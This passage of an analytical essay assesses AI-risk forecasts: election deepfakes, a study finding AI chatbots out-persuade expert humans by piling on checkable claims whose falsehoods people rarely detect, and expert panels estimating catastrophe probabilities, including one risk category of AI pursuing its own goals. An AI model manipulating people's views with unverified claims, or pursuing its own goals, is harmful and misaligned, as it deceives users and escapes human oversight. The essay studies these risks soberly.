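The cost estimates are less decisive than they look. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that the best-known fake of the year, a phone message in President Biden's cloned voice, took 20 minutes and $1 to make. If an impersonator would have charged $300, the saving on one message hardly matters, but a thousand different messages would cost $1,000 instead of $300,000. Kapoor and Narayanan respond that the main obstacle is distribution, because AI doesn't make it any cheaper to reach an audience. Before the elections, they predicted that AI would not cause a flood of effective misinformation. Their forecast has done better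 than the alarming ones so far, although they made that assessment themselves.

### From fakes to votes

A count of fakes says little about the number of people who saw them, and still less about the number who voted differently.

| Outcome | What researchers established | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes made | 78 AI cases in WIRED's database; 133 in a German Marshall Fund list covering a longer period | Fakes that nobody reported or recognised |
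| Audience reached | Up to 20,000 New Hampshire voters received the Biden call | How many listened to it and believed it |
| Votes changed | CETaS found no conclusive evidence of a meaningful effect on results | The size of any effect, in any election |

In January 2025, Stockwell's *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)* gave the British Parliament two reasons to think AI's effect was small: AI produced little misleading material compared with the false statements of politicians and influencers, and the people who consumed deepfakes often already agreed with them. *Don't Panic Yet*, a review of the 2023–2024 elections, similarly argues that other factors mattered much more, including politicians' willingness to lie. Two of the most prominent American falsehoods of autumn 2024, about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief, did not depend on AI.

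These are good reasons to doubt a large effect, but they don't measure its size. In an evenly split electorate, a randomised study would need about 157,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point shift in the vote, which is enough to decide a close race. CREST's *Estimating the effects on the UK of state information, influence and interference* also states that no agreed framework exists for measuring the impact of foreign influence operations. The lack of evidence for an effect is therefore strong evidence against the atomic bomb comparison, but only weak evidence against a half-point shift.

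Whether the warnings were right also depends on which outcome people judge them by. In December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election, citing among other irregularities the non-transparent use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence in the campaign. A forecast that a court would overturn a national election partly because of AI would therefore have come true, although people still dispute whether AI changed who won. The Forum had warned about the legitimacy of elections as well as their results, so the ruling gives its warning some support, but it doesn't establish that AI-made content persuaded anyone.

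### Harm that is diffuse, late or prevented

People who gave the warnings can reply that researchers looked for the wrong harm. Stockwell reports that some British voters were no longer sure which election material was real. One candidate received abuse after a false rumour that he was an AI invention, and pornographic deepfakes of female politicians caused distress and might discourage women from standing. A political scientist quoted by PolitiFact thought deepfakes had effectively stirred up hostility between parties. These are real harms that an election result wouldn't reveal. Researchers could measure some of them, for example by asking voters every year whether they can tell genuine campaign material from fakes. Without such figures from before 2024, it is hard to know how much AI added to these harms.

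Another possible reply is that the harm was merely delayed. CETaS described new forms of misuse in the 2025 elections, including attempts to reduce turnout and to plant false information in the data that chatbots use. In the 2026 US midterms, campaigns used AI openly and on a much larger scale. The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections?* (2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 AI-generated advertisements worth more than $137 million by October, compared with $50,000 in the whole 2024 cycle. After the vote, the estimate was at least $187 million.

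That figure comes from KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026), whose headline is based on the opinions of strategists and analysts. More than 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost, but they might have lost by more without the ads. The spending shows how much campaigns used AI, but many of the ads were too absurd to fool anyone.

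Covert use has also become more sophisticated. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in real news outlets, some of which published them. OpenAI had found no misuse on this scale with GPT-2. However, the Forum's two-year period ended before the midterms, so later events can support a new forecast but not the Forum's original one.

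Finally, preparation may have prevented the harm, which would make the warnings self-defeating forecasts. In December 2023, Arizona officials rehearsed their response to AI attacks in an exercise that the Brennan Center helped run. One scenario involved a fake recording of a state official ordering polling places to stay open. R Street Institute's *Voters Should Prepare for AI Deepfakes Targeting Election Process* counts 20 states with laws on AI-generated election misinformation, 15 of them passed in 2024.

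But most of those laws only require labels, and almost none cover falsehoods about the voting process. The consultant behind the Biden call faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, which may have deterred imitators, but the rules on such calls were years old and not a response to the warnings. The large number of fakes made with ordinary editing also suggests that propagandists went without AI mainly because they didn't need it. Some may have switched to ordinary editing because AI companies refused their requests, which could be checked against the companies' records.

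### Persuasion as a danger criterion

In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework and left it to other policies and investigations of misuse. Persuasive ability is easier to measure than most of the capabilities OpenAI kept in the framework, but it fits the framework's conditions poorly because damage to public debate tends to be gradual and hard to attribute.

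In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first published in June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader. In the main experiments, members of the public rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared the changes in these ratings with those of people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

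| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

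The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages of roughly the same length and speed as the debaters', its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and people were almost completely unable to tell when their partner's claims were false.

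In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. So the effect extends to behaviour, at least when little money is at stake. The score alone can't measure harm, since few people would object to using AI to encourage donations to Save the Children.

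These results are compatible with the studies of the 2024 elections, which mostly counted fake images, videos and recordings. Hackenburg and colleagues tested long conversations, mainly with newer models. Finding few effective deepfakes in an election is therefore little evidence about what persuasive chatbots could do, nor would persuasive chatbots show that a warning about deepfakes was right.

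The ability matters more to society the longer its effect lasts and the more people have such conversations. In September 2026, five to ten months after most of the policy discussions, the researchers contacted participants again. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. The researchers could no longer detect the effect on donations either.

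To move average opinion across a whole electorate by one point, a campaign would have to draw about 8% of voters into such a conversation just before the vote, or about 53% if the conversations took place months earlier. This assumes that voters respond as the paid volunteers did, and moving someone a point on an attitude scale isn't the same as changing their vote. Repeated conversations might sustain or increase the effect, which Hackenburg and colleagues list as a question for future research. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, so a company that built a political slant into its own chatbot wouldn't have to find an audience.

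## Expert panels on AI progress and AI catastrophe

The World Economic Forum asked its network how severe each risk was, and the answers can't be scored against outcomes. Other researchers have asked expert panels for probabilities. Some forecasts from a 2022 tournament can now be scored, while two newer panels have made forecasts of serious harm whose outcomes are not yet known.

### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

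Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the forecasts on those questions with the outcomes.

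Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate overall. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

The two groups differed more on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group assigned to what actually happened on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students:

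| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, as the experts and superforecasters in the virology survey did later. The result on the Olympiad question alone favours the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by a little under four to one. The results on all four questions would favour the experts' by about 65 to one if the questions were independent, but they weren't, because anyone who expected language models to stay weak at reasoning would have been wrong on all four.

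On climate technology, the experts were less accurate than the superforecasters. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50. It actually cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Two fields are too few to show whether experts generally expect faster progress than superforecasters.

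Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

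### Accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk

The organisers had hoped that short-run results would show whose forecasts of catastrophe to trust, but so far they don't. The correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If one forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at 20%, their scores on the short-run questions give little reason to trust one over the other.

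A modest link could still exist, because with 169 participants a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant. The accuracy scores also cover energy, bioweapons and nuclear weapons as well as AI, so they are an imprecise measure of how well someone understands AI.

Surprising benchmark results are not enough to determine how far to raise an estimate of the risk, which also depends on how many people would misuse AI and how well governments would contain it.

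### Eighteen risks at 10% or more

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three. The experts judged 24 risks, from toxic content to AI systems that pursue their own goals.

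Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the five years to late 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, and "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". The experts did this once for business as usual, in which organisations and governments add no new safeguards specific to AI, and again for a future with "pragmatic and cost-effective" safeguards.

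Under business as usual, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. These are the five with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
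| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

The study's web page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, presents the experts' estimates as grounds for action, because most risk-governance frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years intolerable. But in the paper, Saeri and colleagues write that the percentages summarise belief "rather than calibrated real-world frequencies" and that 10% is not an objective threshold. Safety limits in other industries apply to real frequencies, so comparing the estimates with those limits depends on the estimates being calibrated, which nobody has tested.

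The answer format may have inflated the lower figures. An expert who had no idea and spread the points evenly would give catastrophe a 20% chance. Even with safeguards, all 24 risks came out at 5% or more, including toxic content and AI that works less well for some groups of people. One of the 24 was harm to AI systems themselves, which none of the study's ten areas of harm covered directly. Several experts said their ratings of this risk reflected uncertainty about the framing.

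### An AI disaster by 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public new questions in waves. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. The vast majority of forecasts predicted much slower progress than the heads of AI companies have suggested in their statements about imminent superintelligence.

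These experts have also tended to underestimate benchmark scores. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI model of 2026 to reach 14% accuracy on a set of hard programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that benchmark results exceeded most participants' near-term expectations.

The ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered harm and included a question on whether an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. Participants most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

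The institute's account of the timing is ambiguous. It reports that, if such an event occurs, both experts and superforecasters see even odds of it happening by 2035. The next sentence gives "a one-in-four chance of such an event happening by 2031" without making clear whether this also assumes that the event occurs. If it does, the experts' probability for 2031 is roughly

*0.62 × 0.25 ≈ 15%*

If it doesn't, the probability is 25%. The lower figure fits the other answers better, because the probability then rises fairly steadily, from about 15% in 2031 to 31% in 2035 and 62% in 2050. If it started at 25%, it would rise only six points in the four years after 2031.

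LEAP's experts gave far lower probabilities for an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. If AI progresses slowly, the median expert put the probability at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%. The institute describes the rapid-progress figures as roughly five times higher, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the 2030 figure is more than twelve times higher.

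### Adding up the risks

Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the chance that at least one of the 24 risks would turn catastrophic. If 18 risks each have a 10% chance and are independent, that chance is

*1 − (1 − 0.10)¹⁸ ≈ 85%*

If 18 events each have a 10% probability and always occur together, the probability of at least one is also 10%. The panel's highest probability for a single event was 21.5%, so its averages, taken as one person's beliefs, imply a probability of at least 21.5% and perhaps more than 85% that one or more will occur. Lugar's survey of weapons experts had the same gap.

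Saeri and colleagues warn in a footnote that their result doesn't mean experts see a high probability of at least one catastrophe, since the outcomes are probably correlated. News coverage made the result easier to misread. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) described a catastrophic outcome as "an event", although the experts were judging five years of harm. A University of Queensland press release (2026) summed up the 18 results as "at least a 10 per cent chance" of catastrophe, which is correct as a minimum but leaves out how high the chance might be.

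LEAP provides a check on the Delphi study's estimates. Any single AI-driven event that killed a million people or did $100 billion in damage would also meet LEAP's definition, which has a death threshold 20,000 times lower than the Delphi study's. Anyone who applied both definitions to single events should therefore give LEAP's event at least as high a probability. Yet LEAP's experts put it at about 15% by 2031, below the Delphi study's minimum of 21.5% and far below 85%. If LEAP's figure is actually 25%, it is compatible with the minimum but still far below 85%.

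The two panels consisted of different people answering different questions, so neither has contradicted itself. But a government would have to decide how the Delphi study's risks overlap and what the study's experts were counting as a catastrophe before it could adopt both sets of numbers.

### Why the two panels are so far apart

Overlap among the risks could account for most of the gap. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that AI develops in a way that gives each of the 18 risks a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that otherwise none of them can cause one. Each risk then has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is only about 25%, because catastrophes can happen only in that one-in-four case.

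The categories also overlap in meaning. If a company rushed out an unsafe model to beat a rival, under weak regulation, and criminals used it for a devastating cyberattack, experts could count the attack under four categories: competition, governance failure, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. Saeri and colleagues say in their supplement that the categories were designed to be mutually exclusive, but they concede in the main text that dangerous capabilities overlaps in practice with weapons and cyberattacks. These two risks have the highest probabilities in the table above.

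The definitions of harm differ too. LEAP's question requires an event, while the Delphi panel could add up smaller losses over five years. One Delphi participant, quoted in PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, objected that 200 graphic designers each losing a year's pay of $50,000 would push the damage past $1 million, the lower limit for "substantial" harm. Two million people each losing $50,000 would likewise count as a catastrophe, even if other people gained more than that. This may be why the estimates for unemployment and inequality stayed above 10% even with safeguards.

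The researchers raised the financial threshold for catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion because pilot testing showed that some risks were causing more than $10 billion in damage a year. The change left a gap between "severe" losses, which stop at $10 billion, and catastrophe, so an expert who expected $50 billion in losses had no level to choose.

Each panel sets one threshold for deaths and another for financial damage, and the two are far from equivalent. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* quotes a question from Manifold, a prediction market, that counts each death as $10 million of damage. At that rate, the Delphi study's threshold of one million deaths equals $10 trillion, 100 times its financial threshold, so financial damage would qualify as a catastrophe more easily than deaths would. LEAP's threshold of 50 deaths equals $500 million, 1/200 of its financial threshold, so a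 deadly accident would qualify more easily than financial damage would. The Delphi study also counts harms with no obvious price, such as a global loss of privacy.

Changing the financial threshold can make a big difference to a forecast. The Metaculus question *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* covers events that cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and in January 2025 Metaculus forecasters gave such an event a 75% chance. The death threshold is higher than LEAP's, so the much higher probability than LEAP's must come from the lower financial threshold or from differences between the two groups of forecasters.

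The business-as-usual scenario explains less of the gap between the two panels than it seems to. LEAP's experts forecast what they thought would happen, including any new safeguards, so the fairer comparison might be with the Delphi study's other scenario, in which governments and companies add safeguards. In that scenario, only five of the 24 risks stay above 10%, but the other 19 are still at 5% or more. If all 24 are independent, the chance of at least one occurring is about 80%, compared with at least 89% under business as usual. The minimum chance, which assumes the risks overlap completely, falls further, from 21.5% to 12%, and is compatible with LEAP's 15%. The two panels can therefore agree if safeguards are added and the risks overlap almost completely.

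Another part of the gap may arise because Saeri and colleagues report means and LEAP reports medians. If seven out of ten experts say 5% and three say 40%, the mean is 15.5% and the median is 5%. The Delphi experts disagreed most about how much probability to assign to catastrophe, where a few high answers can raise the mean. The data are public, so anyone can calculate the medians.

Recruitment probably matters as well. Saeri and colleagues contacted 826 experts directly or through referrals, and 163 of them took part. Others came through professional networks or a self-nomination form. The researchers acknowledge that volunteers may be more worried than their colleagues, and that each expert rated the areas where they might be most concerned. LEAP's participants, by contrast, forecast many subjects. A member of its team wrote in the comments on *Introducing LEAP* that the institute usually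 studies risks in separate projects so it can recruit people who know the details.

On at least one question, the probability of the AI-driven event, LEAP's superforecasters gave a higher estimate than its experts did, so the gap may not be due to AI specialists being more alarmed than trained forecasters.

### What will settle soon

The earliest useful result will be the losses from cyber-enabled crime that people report to the FBI. They rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. LEAP's experts forecast later totals for slow and rapid AI progress through 2030, and the last column extends the average growth rate from 2022 to 2025:

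| Year | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Past growth continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion | $27 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion | $43 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | $87 billion |

For 2026, the trend lies between the experts' two forecasts, so losses near $27 billion would be little evidence of whether they understood AI's effect on crime. Losses of $40 billion would be evidence against both forecasts. The 2031 forecasts differ more from the trend, because the experts expect growth to slow even if AI progresses rapidly. Simple extrapolation did at least as well as people in the 2022 tournament, so it's a fair baseline for comparison. None of these totals separates crimes that involved AI from the rest, so an accurate forecast of losses wouldn't show that AI caused them.

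Whether an event counts towards a forecast can depend on a few words in the question. In another LEAP question, the median expert and the median superforecaster each gave a 50% chance that the US, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The institute ruled that the order didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

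The ruling follows the question's wording, and without fixed wording people could claim almost any government action as a success. But a forecaster who predicted that a government would soon cut off access to a leading model would have got no credit despite being right about the politics. A similar order before the release might have counted if the government had given safety as its reason. Anyone who later uses this question to judge how well experts foresee regulation should also consider this near miss.

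Wording can also change what a forecast means. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that LEAP asked what share of its panel would describe AI progress as "rapid" in 2030, then reported the answers as the probability of rapid progress. An expert might see a 30% chance of rapid progress and expect the whole panel to agree on whether it had happened. The expert's average forecast for the share would then be 30%, but the most likely share would be zero. LEAP's team corrected the description and said the main findings were unaffected. An advantage of LEAP's question is that the panel can settle it by voting.

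More of the 2022 tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Other questions concern the number of deadly international health emergencies and the use of nuclear weapons. The institute plans to use longer-range results to check again whether accurate forecasters hold different views about existential risk than less accurate ones.

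The Delphi study's five-year period also ends in 2030, but the study has no rules for deciding whether an outcome such as a "global loss of privacy" has happened. Even if everyone agrees that no catastrophe occurred, how strongly that result favours LEAP's 15% estimate will depend on what chance of at least one catastrophe the panel's answers imply. If they imply 85%, the result would favour LEAP by nearly six to one, but if they imply 21.5%, by only about 1.1 to one. Saeri and colleagues could narrow this range by asking the same experts, before 2030, how likely they think at least one catastrophe is.
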